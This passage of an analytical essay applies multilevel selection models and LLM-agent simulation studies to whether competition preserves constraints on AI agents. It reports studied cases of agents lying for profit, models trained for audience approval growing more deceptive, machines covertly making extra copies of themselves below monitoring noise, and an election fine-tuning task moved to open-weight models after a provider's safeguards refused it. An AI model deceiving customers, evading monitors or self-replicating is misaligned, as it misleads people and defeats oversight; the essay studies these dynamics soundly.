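- λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. It equals Λ × w_G / w_I, where Λ is how often groups replicate compared with individuals, and w_G and w_I are how strongly payoffs affect the replication of groups and of individuals.
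- θ measures how rare nearly full cooperation is among the groups at the start. When u is small, the share of groups with fewer than a fraction u of defectors is roughly proportional to u to the power θ. In the simplest such distribution, 10% of groups start with under 10% defectors if θ = 1, but only 0.1% do if θ = 3.

The threshold therefore rises with the private gain from defecting among cooperators and falls with the group's gain from full cooperation. With c = 1 and b = 5, it is θ × 1/4, so if θ = 1, λ must exceed 0.25. If groups replicate a hundredth as often as individuals (Λ = 0.01), payoffs must affect groups more than 25 times as strongly as they affect individuals. This quantifies Frank's point that local competition often dominates because it happens more often.

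The formula comes from comparing two rates. In a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, the share of defectors grows at rate c. A group that is still highly cooperative after a long time must therefore have started with almost no defectors, and groups that started with few enough become scarcer at rate θ × c. But highly cooperative groups replicate faster than groups of defectors, by λ × (b − c). Cooperation survives if λ × (b − c) is larger than θ × c. Cooney and Mori (2022) proved in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* that the threshold holds beyond the donation game, for any smoothly varying growth rates under which defectors always do better than cooperators inside a group and a group of cooperators outgrows a group of defectors.

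Crossing the threshold does not eliminate defectors. In the donation game, the average share of cooperators settles at 1 − λ*/λ, which gives the following figures for c = 1 and b = 5:

| Strength of between-group competition (λ) | Long-run cooperators, θ = 1 | Long-run cooperators, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 70% |

The threshold depends on the starting mix of groups as well as the payoffs. If no group starts with more than, say, 95% cooperators, θ is infinite and no amount of competition between groups can preserve cooperation. This was true of the two markets in the earlier example, which started at 80% and 20%. If some groups start with only cooperators, θ and the threshold are both 0.

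This result is encouraging for constrained agents, because a firm can easily run only copies of one constrained model, whereas animal groups are rarely so uniform. But it assumes no mutation, so a group made up only of cooperators never acquires a defector. In a firm, a defector appears as soon as an employee rewrites an agent's instructions or installs an unconstrained agent from another supplier.

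### When some rule-breaking helps the group

In the cases so far, more cooperation has always been better for the group, but if d is negative enough, a group does best with a mix of types. Suppose a firm gains its suppliers' trust once most of its purchasing agents are honest, and a few agents that bluff can then get discounts without damaging that trust. The firm would earn most with, say, three-quarters of its agents constrained.

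In Cooney's model, no amount of competition between firms pushes them all to that profitable mix, because the long-run average payoff can never exceed that of a group made up entirely of cooperators. If a mixed group would earn more than that, the population ends up with fewer cooperators than is best for the groups. Cooney calls this the shadow of lower-level selection.

In an example from Cooney and Mori, a group of defectors earns 2 per member, a group of cooperators earns 2.5, and a group with 75% cooperators earns the most, about 2.56. Yet as λ grows without limit, groups gather around 50% cooperators, where they earn exactly 2.5. They don't stay at 75% because selection inside each group keeps lowering its share of cooperators, and only groups that began near full cooperation can replace those that have declined. As a group's share of cooperators falls, the group earns more than 2.5,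 and so multiplies faster than average, until it reaches 50%. Groups therefore become most numerous at that point.

The groups lose little income in this example, but they lose a third of the cooperators they would have at the best mix. In a more extreme case, where groups do best with an even mix, Cooney found that competition between groups cannot sustain cooperation. In that case, a group of cooperators earns no more than a group of defectors, so the denominator of the threshold is zero.

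For AI agents, this means competition between firms is a poor safeguard against rule-breaking that is profitable in small amounts. Firms would have no reason to eliminate it, and selection among their agents would increase it beyond the point where it is profitable. A firm could prevent that increase by fixing the share of each type of agent instead of letting agents compete for work, but this would still leave the amount of rule-breaking that is best for the firm, which may be far more than is best for its customers.

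How much selection within groups limits cooperation depends on the game. In a threshold public goods game, a group receives most of its benefit once enough members contribute. Boza and Számadó, in *Beneficial laggards*, simulated such games with selection both within and between groups and found that cooperators and free riders could coexist stably. Free riders helped by keeping the group from investing more than it needed to. A plausible reason for the difference is that a member whose contribution takes the group over the threshold gains from making it, so selection within the group does not always favour free riders. A constraint might work this way if a firm passes an audit once 90% of its agents comply.

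*The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows another way cheaters can help cooperators. In its main model, groups die at a fixed overall rate, so each group is safer when there are more of them. Cheaters reproduce faster, which makes groups fill up and split sooner. Without that growth, the whole population may die out, cooperators included. Cheaters gave cooperators no such help when a group's survival did not depend on the make-up of other groups. The closest parallel for AI would be a young industry in which regulators or lawsuits close a fixed number of firms each year, so rapid expansion by careless agents lowers the risk to every firm. This is a rather special case, but it shows that unconstrained agents do not always make their group less likely to survive.

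### How strict the constraint is

Restraint also comes in degrees. An agent may refuse only to tell outright lies, or it may volunteer every fact that weakens its bargaining position. Cooney, Levin and colleagues model this by varying how much effort cooperators put in. Each player earns its partner's effort multiplied by the difference between a constant and its own effort. Higher effort raises what a group of cooperators earns, up to a point, but it also raises what a defector gains by exploiting them.

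If the constant is 4, defectors put in an effort of 0.5, and θ and λ both equal 1, a group does best when everyone puts in an effort of 2, which earns them 4 each. But cooperators who put in that much effort survive only if λ is above 1.33, so they die out, leaving defectors who earn 1.75 each. Cooperators who put in an effort of 1 only need λ above 0.4, so they persist, and the population earns 2.5 on average, more than it does under the stricter standard.

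A developer or regulator who relies on competition between firms to maintain a constraint faces the same choice. When that competition is weak, a modest constraint that firms keep may achieve more than a demanding one they abandon. As that competition grows stronger, the best constraint that firms can sustain gets closer to the ideal one.

### Reciprocity and assortment

Besides competition between groups, indirect reciprocity and assortment can help cooperators by reducing what a defector can gain from them. Under indirect reciprocity, cooperators recognise a defector by its reputation with probability q and refuse to help it. Under assortment, an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the group otherwise.

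With c = 1 and b = 5, a defector among cooperators normally earns 1 more than they do. If cooperators recognise it 10% of the time, it loses a tenth of the benefit, and its advantage falls to 0.5. That halves Cooney's threshold, from θ/4 to θ/8. At 20%, both the advantage and the threshold fall to zero. Assortment has the same effect at the same percentages. A firm could produce indirect reciprocity by keeping a shared record of its agents' conduct, so that agents can refuse to share information with, or pass work to, any agent with a history of deception.

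Reciprocity and competition between groups can also sustain cooperation together when neither would alone. Suppose the benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, cooperators recognise half of all defectors, and θ equals λ. Reciprocity in a single group would need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2, and so would competition between groups without reciprocity. With both, the ratio required by Cooney, Levin and colleagues' formula is only 1.33, so cooperation survives.

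In the same paper, the required ratio can rise or fall when individuals interact only with a fixed set of neighbours. When successful individuals reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, having four neighbours raises the ratio from 2 to 3. When an individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.86. Whether organising agents into small teams helps may therefore depend on how vacancies arise and who competes for them.

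### The stag hunt

Reciprocity can even turn the game into a stag hunt, in which each type earns more than the other once it is common enough, so a group tips towards full cooperation or full defection. If cooperators recognise 40% of defectors, again with c = 1 and b = 5, they earn more than defectors wherever they make up over 37.5% of the group. Below that share they earn less, because most of the others they meet are defectors and they fail to recognise 60% of them.

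Cooney (2019) proved in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* that in a stag hunt, any competition between groups (λ above zero) is enough for cooperators to take over every group, as long as some groups start close to full cooperation. Cooney adds that it should be enough for some groups to start above the tipping point. Selection inside those groups favours cooperation, so they don't lose cooperators while they compete with other groups. They also earn more than groups of defectors, and even a slight advantage in replication lets them take over if it lasts long enough.

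In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) obtained the same result when groups compete in pairs and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. They note that it resembles earlier work by Boyd and Richerson on competition between groups that have settled into different stable customs. The shadow of lower-level selection also seemed to persist in their simulations, which suggests that neither result depends on exactly how groups compete.

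In a stag hunt, the practical problem for AI agents is establishing restraint rather than maintaining it. Once a firm gets enough of its agents to check one another's records, it no longer needs constant pressure from rivals to keep them honest. But the mathematical result concerns the very long run. If λ is tiny, groups of cooperators may take an impractically long time to displace the rest, and the model assumes that nothing else disturbs them in the meantime.

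### Benefits that reach rival groups

All these thresholds assume that cooperation helps the group that practises it, but sometimes the benefit goes to rivals instead. An AI firm that avoids scandals may improve the whole industry's reputation, while it alone bears the disadvantages of its restraint. The firms then face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, as well as the one among their agents.

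*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) simulates this situation with groups of about 100 individuals. Each group's average level of cooperation is its move in a second prisoner's dilemma against other groups. If every group can interact with every other, selection opposes cooperation both within and between groups, and cooperation disappears. The simulations instead place the groups in a ring, where each plays only against its two neighbours, and cooperation can persist. Cooperative groups form clusters and receive most of the benefits they produce.

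Cooperation also reached higher levels when selection compared neighbouring groups, for example by replacing a group that died with the more successful of its two neighbours, than when it picked out the best or worst group in the whole population. The best groups tend to be surrounded by other cooperative groups, so their offspring mostly replace those groups and cooperation does not spread.

AI firms that sell the same service worldwide seem closer to the unfavourable case, because they all compete with each other and a good reputation for the industry helps both careful and careless firms. Local competition is more plausible where customers compare a few suppliers in one country or profession and those suppliers share a reputation that outsiders do not.

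## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Threshold theory usually assumes that each type of player behaves in a fixed way. Language models instead write strategies that respond to other players' actions, and these strategies differ between models. Several research teams have simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread.

### Simulated users who copy one another

Richard Willis and colleagues ran the simulation of 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. In half of the prompts they asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". Each model then turned its own strategies into code. This produced 512 strategies for each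 combination of model, attitude and game.

Each game lasts 20 rounds. Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which doubles and pays out equally to everyone in the group.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives two units if at least half of the group contributes. Players who do not contribute also keep one unit.
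- **Common pool:** players harvest a shared stock. It recovers fully if everyone takes the smaller of two amounts, but if everyone takes the larger amount in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

In each generation, the simulation forms random groups until every user has played four games. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. Success affects copying only moderately. The chance of copying is 50% if the two users earned the same, and 73% if the other user earned the maximum possible and the one copying earned the minimum. Users also switch model or attitude at random, with a 0.25% chance of each per generation. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and there were 100 runs for each game and group size.

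The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

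If payoffs had no effect on copying, random switching would keep the collective share at about 50% on average. So except in the common pool game, selection still favoured the selfish attitude in groups of four, though less strongly than in larger groups. When the researchers made copying four times as sensitive to payoffs, the collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common pool game.

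Welfare in that common pool game nevertheless rose to 94%. By then 87% of users were running Gemini with a selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish strategies still harvest sustainably in small groups. In the collective risk game, collective strategies often contribute when the group already has enough contributors. The share of users with a collective attitude therefore only roughly indicates how much restraint their assistants show.

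### Whether group selection explains the difference

The researchers think the collective attitude probably survived better in groups of four because of group selection. A small random group is more likely to consist entirely of collective users. If such groups earn much more than others, their higher earnings can offset what collective users lose in mixed groups.

The Price equation gives a way to check this for the public goods game. Suppose for simplicity that each player either always cooperates or always defects. A defector earns 1 more per round than a cooperator in the same group, while members of an all-cooperator group earn 1 more each than members of an all-defector group. When groups form at random, the between-group share of variance is 1 divided by the group size. The two kinds of selection, per unit of variance in the trait, are then:

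| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group share of variance | 25% | 1.6% |
| Within-group selection | −0.75 | −0.98 |
| Between-group selection | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.97 |

The total is also the amount a player loses by cooperating. A player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of it in a group of n, and so loses 1 − 2/n. Larger groups therefore increase the individual's loss from cooperating and also reduce the variation between groups. Each term accounts for half of the difference between the two totals. Contextual analysis would attribute the whole difference to the group, because a player's own contribution always reduces their payoff by 1 and only the benefit from having cooperative groupmates changes.

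Both totals are negative, so players who always cooperate should nearly disappear in groups of either size. By a rough calculation from the simulation's rates of copying and random switching, they should make up about 2% of users. Their actual shares were 40% and 11%, so these must depend on how the strategies respond to one another.

Many of the collective strategies are conditional. In four-player public goods games, Gemini's were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule that requires only one. In a group of four, a single defection can therefore end other players' cooperation, which leaves the defector worse off too. In a group of 64, each of the others sees only one more defector among 63 players. Reciprocity is therefore another reason for small groups to do better. It can work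 together with group selection, because if conditional cooperators lose little to selfish groupmates, even a modest advantage for cooperative groups may almost make up for that loss.

The researchers also increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16. They had reasoned that when users play few games, the effects of lucky groupings persist and selection between groups could act on them. The collective share changed by at most two percentage points in any game, at either group size. This is evidence against luck as the main explanation, but not against selection between groups in general, because extra games even out each user's luck without changing what users of that type earn on average, and at this strength of selection the chance of copying rises almost in proportion to payoff.

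A cleaner experiment would keep groups at four players and change only who plays with whom. In the simplified public goods game, players who always cooperate would become more common once more than half of the variance in cooperation was between groups. Under random grouping, that share is 25%.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the levels, because it keeps the group size at six and varies the number of agents in the population. Each of the six players in a group starts with 40 units and can contribute some in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have kept. Within a group, players who contribute less can expect to end up with more.

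The researchers had five deployed models play this game and used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. When the population was only six agents, it formed a single group, so there was no selection between groups, and imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be in use.

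At catastrophe risks of 50% and 90%, imitation among 30 agents in random groups of six instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share. The change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10%, Qwen3-235B won in both populations. The result is fairly fragile, since the winner changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models. Population size also affects how easily a newcomer takes over by chance.

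*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026) directly compares individual and group selection. Prompts ended in defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

### Cooperation without competing groups

Cooperative strategies can also win within a single population, without competition between groups. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four models from three companies, using a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. The strategies then played one another in 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas.

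The payoffs fed into a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size. At each step, one agent reproduces and its copy replaces another agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The process continues until every agent is of one type. The population had 12 agents, and each condition ran 500 times. In half of the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, to represent mistakes.

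| Starting mix (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Mistakes | Runs ending all aggressive, range over 12 combinations of model and prompt | Expected without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | No | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8, 2, 2 | No | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8, 2, 2 | Yes | 52–77% | 67% |

When the population started evenly split and no mistakes occurred, the most common result was an all-cooperative population in ten of the 12 combinations and an all-neutral one in the other two.

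This is because, when GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies from the plainest prompt, cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round against each other, while aggressive ones earned only 1.08 against them. Cooperative strategies also did slightly better against aggressive opponents, earning 1.07 per round compared with 1.02 for aggressive strategies. Reciprocity had turned the prisoner's dilemma into the game listed in the earlier table as a prisoner's delight.

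Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a stag hunt instead when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world scenario. Excluding neutral agents, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones only if they made up at least about 28% of the population. In runs that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, cooperative strategies began below that level, and 65% of those runs ended with only aggressive agents.

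Mistakes helped aggressive strategies in all 12 combinations when the population started evenly mixed, probably because a strategy that punishes defection can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. An honest purchasing agent that misquotes a price could lose suppliers' trust in the same way.

These results look much better for cooperation than those for the 512 users, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection process or the population size explains the gap. The number of players in each game seems more likely to explain it. In a pair, a player who stops cooperating punishes only the defector, but in a large anonymous group they hurt everyone. The 512 users did far worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four, although the population size and the selection process stayed the same. GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both studies, and its cooperative strategies did well in pairs, but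 in groups of 64 its selfish strategies spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

A strategy's success also depends on which other strategies remain in the population. In one example from *CoopEval* (2026), the model Qwen-30B performed second best in an evenly mixed population but second worst after selection had changed the mix. A leaderboard based on an even mix can therefore be a poor predictor of which model will spread.

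### Groups that keep their members

Unlike random groups that last for one game, firms keep most of their practices from one month to the next. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models lasting groups. The trait that evolves in the model is how people use AI, not a property of AI agents. "Complement" users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let AI produce most of the output.

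In each generation, everyone tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person in their group. Most learners fall short of that person, but a few do better, and the best of them becomes the next model to learn from. The researchers assume that AI reduces both the average learning error and the spread of results, and that substitute use reduces both more than complement use does. If everyone uses AI in the same way, average skill rises each generation roughly in proportion to:

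spread × (0.577 + ln N) − error

where N is the number of learners. In one comparison, complement use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitute use cuts both by 50%. Suppose that without AI the error is 1 and the spread 0.5, and that there are 1,000 learners. When both types learn from the same person, substitute users end up 0.36 below that person's skill on average and complement users 0.53 below. Substitute users therefore look more successful, and others copy them. But a population of complement users improves about twice as fast, because its wider spread produces better people to learn from. In the simulated version of this comparison, the group with complement users overtook the one with substitute users after 18 generations.

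To add competition between groups, the researchers divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started with no AI users, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People chose whose way of using AI to copy from within their own group with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the whole population. When this probability was zero, substitute use took over. In one run where it was 0.85, complement use spread to all three groups. In a wider sweep with 100 runs per setting, the boundary between these outcomes was higher, above about 0.9.

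The sweep is better evidence than the single run, because the settings printed for the single run give both uses the same reduction in error. With those settings, substitute users would have no advantage inside a group. This may be a misprint, since substitute use won in the matching run without groups.

A probability of 0.9 allows very little outside influence. With three equal groups, a third of random encounters are also within the group, so only about 7% of all encounters are with outsiders. The model also builds in a difference between the groups from the start. It therefore shows that a strong boundary can preserve a difference long enough for the better group to pull ahead, but it doesn't show how such a difference would arise.

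The closest parallel for AI agents is a constraint that makes an agent look worse than its colleagues in any given month but helps the firm improve over several years. A manager who compares agents monthly would drop the constraint before the benefit appeared.

### Teams with a rival

Competition between groups can also change how existing agents behave, without any selection. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, placed six copies of one model in two teams of three and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They compared three conditions:

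- **Repeated play:** every agent plays every other, with the goal of the highest personal score.
- **Team rivalry:** agents play only members of the other team, with the goal of the highest team score.
- **Both:** every agent plays every other, with the goal of high personal and team scores.

The researchers ran each condition five times with each of three small open models. The share of moves that were cooperative was:

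| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Combining repeated play with rivalry clearly raised cooperation for Qwen3 and Phi-4. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but it did worst on questions about the game, so its choices may be weak evidence about strategy.

The gain for Qwen3 and Phi-4 came mainly from cooperation between teammates. The opening moves, made before agents could tell which team their opponent belonged to, give some evidence of a wider effect. Qwen3 cooperated on 39% of opening moves in the combined condition, compared with 27% with repeated play alone, and Phi-4 on 43%, compared with 29%. But two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent could still help the agent's own team. When every opponent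 was an outsider, cooperation hardly changed for Qwen3 and fell for Phi-4, so rivalry seems to have done little to increase cooperation with outsiders.

The instructions alone could explain much of the gain. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their team 6 points per round, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent whose goal includes the team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if the rival team poses no threat. Changing the goal also changed behaviour in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026). When told to maximise the group's total energy instead of their own, agents began donating energy to reactivate others, sometimes sacrificing their own survival.

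No agent in Tonini and Galke's tournament multiplied or disappeared because of its score, so the experiment doesn't measure selection at either level. It is better evidence of what a manager might achieve by rewarding agents for the firm's results. Such rewards could make agents more honest with colleagues without making them more honest with customers.

### From simulated groups to firms

Simulations can show that selection changes the behaviour of AI agents even if no agent is trying to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts answer arithmetic problems. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they were doing.

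Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged agents for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less spent less and made more mistakes. A firm could lose a constraint in the same way. If agents that check their permissions use more tokens, a manager who selects for low running costs will also select against checking.

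The researchers also ran a version with random replacement and no selection, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but rewriting prompts may itself have made the agents more careful. Any analysis of a real firm's records would need a similar comparison, because a change in its agents' honesty might come from a model update rather than competition.

Researchers chose the payoffs in all these simulations, so the results cannot show how much business a real firm would gain or lose by using constrained agents. A collective attitude is also different from a constraint, since a constrained purchasing agent can bargain as hard as possible for its own firm, provided that it doesn't lie. In the games of cooperation and defection above, agents cannot deceive a customer or exceed a permission. Vending-Bench lets agents lie for profit, but it does not copy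 the winning agents.

The simulated groups also differ from firms in ways that affect the result. If each firm runs 64 copies of one model, all of the variance lies between firms, compared with an expected 1.6% between random groups of 64. The poor results in large groups apply better to 64 unrelated users whose assistants share a resource, such as an online service with limited capacity.

Firms can also audit agents, remove those that break rules and keep records of individual conduct, none of which the 512 users could do. But a large firm may come to resemble the random groups if each department chooses its own agents and managers compare those agents on cost.

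## Whether dropping constraints pays inside a market

Whether constrained agents gain overall depends on how the benefit to their group compares with what each agent loses by being constrained. The example of the two markets assumed a loss of 0.1 copies per round. In an actual market the loss could be much larger or zero, or restraint could be a gain if it brings in work. From here on, the group is a market, meaning all the agents that compete for the same customers and suppliers, whichever firms run them.

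### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues on theoretical grounds that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. Firms will give agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law". Less responsible firms will weaken these, for example to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker rule may obey the law nearly all the time, but can break it when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be noticed. Agents with weaker constraints therefore tend to do better, because they have options that strictly law-abiding agents lack.

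Competition then spreads the weaker rule. Firms copy designs that outperform their own, and one careful developer cannot stop this by building only constrained agents, since others will supply unconstrained ones. Oversight also weakens, because managers check an agent's work closely at first but drop the checks to save money after months without a correction. Rule-breaking then becomes harder to catch. Hendrycks presents all this as hypothetical and far from certain.

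It is almost a truism that an agent making a single decision by itself can't lose by having an extra option, provided it chooses well. A market is different because other people and agents react.

So the extra options have to be profitable after accounting for detection and retaliation. Suppose a lie to a supplier saves $100, and the supplier discovers 5% of lies and takes back the saving. Lying pays on average unless each discovery costs the liar more than $1,900 on top of the lost saving. If the supplier discovers 20% of lies, the break-even penalty falls to $400. An agent that can estimate these odds for each lie will tell only the profitable ones, so the existence of penalties doesn't refute Hendrycks's argument. But an agent that misjudges the odds could easily do worse than one that never lies.

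The argument also depends on suppliers and rivals treating constrained and unconstrained agents alike. If they can tell which agents keep their word, they may offer some deals only to those agents, which makes having fewer options an advantage. Customers and courts can also affect whether dropping constraints is profitable, mostly by rewarding or punishing the firm behind the agent.

### Machines bought on noisy evidence

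Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine detection in a model economy. Each firm owns one machine and buys electricity for it from a fixed total supply. The machine's software makes it produce h copies of itself, software included, before it produces goods for people. People cannot edit the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets. When the market is in balance, every machine leaves one copy, so the efficient machine has h = 1. A machine with h above 1 uses some of its owner's resources to make extra copies of itself, as an AI agent might if it spent part of a client's budget promoting other agents like it.

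If buyers can identify every machine's software, each type has its own price, and the price of self-promoting machines can fall to zero. A firm that owns one then earns nothing from copies of it, so it doesn't buy the electricity to make them, and the type cannot spread. If all types sold for the same price, firms would be indifferent between making copies and making goods, and self-promoting machines would multiply even though buyers could identify them.

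If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, a self-promoting machine gets as much electricity as any other and leaves more copies of itself. In the only stable outcome, machines make only other machines and people consume nothing.

Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in the more realistic case where buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's parent made. If the error is never more than a, an efficient machine's reading lies between 1 − a and 1 + a, and only a reading above 1 + a gives a self-promoting machine away. Even if the market then destroys all of that machine's copies, the average number that survive is

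h × (chance that the reading is no higher than 1 + a)

For example, let the maximum error be 0.1, and let errors become steadily rarer towards that maximum (a triangular distribution):

| Extra copies made | Chance of detection | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

A machine that makes 1% too many copies almost always goes undetected, because only a nearly maximal error would expose it. It therefore outgrows the efficient machines, though it takes about 140 generations to double in number relative to them. A machine that makes 5% too many copies dies out. More accurate monitoring reduces the largest deviation that can spread, from just under 2% here to about 0.02% if the maximum error is 0.01, but never to zero. Ely and Szentes prove that zero consumption is the only stable outcome, however small the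 noise.

Ely and Szentes's proof depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the market would detect a 1% excess 5% of the time, and an average of only 0.96 copies would survive. They exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum error.

The model also assumes that buyers treat any reading an efficient machine could have produced as innocent, so they never mark a machine down for a suspiciously high one, and that nobody inspects or retrains machines. The proof shows that the efficient outcome can't withstand small deviations and that zero consumption, once reached, is stable. It doesn't show how the market gets from one to the other, and real buyers would presumably notice along the way that something was wrong. The result is more persuasive as an argument that prices and penalties can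 eliminate gross violations and still leave room for a slightly false quote or a small overcharge.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

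For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, read both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it on the message most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought of them. The trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

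According to the abstract, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Candidates gained 4.9% in votes, while disinformation in their statements rose by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. Social media posts drew 7.5% more engagement, but disinformation in them rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

These percentages need some unpacking. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% more sales means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of comparisons. The rises in misconduct are relative to the models' starting rates, which were below 8% for every kind except populist rhetoric (23% for Llama and 27% for Qwen). And only the social media figures come from a single model trained in a single way:

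| Task, model and training | Gain over 50% | Flagged as false, before | Flagged as false, after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
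| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales gain also appeared with human participants, who preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

El and Zou's work is also relevant to Hendrycks's claim that one careful developer can't stop the rest. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election task, but they could still run the task on Qwen and Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

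### Whether the deception won the customers

The false claims were too rare to explain much of the increase in sales. GPT-4o flagged them in 2.6% of the pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback. Even if every one of those pitches won, the others must have won at least 54.8% of their comparisons to produce the overall figure of 55.9%. If deceptive pitches always won, they would still have to make up at least 12% of all pitches to account for the whole gain. A human check of 20 pitches found two deceptive ones that GPT-4o had missed, but it would have had to miss more than three-quarters of all deceptive pitches for the true share to reach 12%.

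Success and deception also didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts won more engagement and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience using attributes such as age and income instead of biographies, the average gain in sales roughly doubled, but misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% instead of 29%. Election disinformation didn't change on average.

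So most of the deception seems to have accompanied the gain rather than caused it. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded vivid, specific pitches, and a model that lacks details sometimes invents them. For example, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

Biologists call the same pattern hitchhiking, in which a harmless or even harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. The spread of such a trait still counts as selection under the Price equation. But if false claims are hitchhiking, a firm could remove them and keep nearly all of its sales, so a constraint against them would cost very little in this market. Researchers could test this by discarding the false pitches before training and seeing how much of the gain remains. El and Zou propose something similar as future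 work, using automated checks to suppress misconduct during training.

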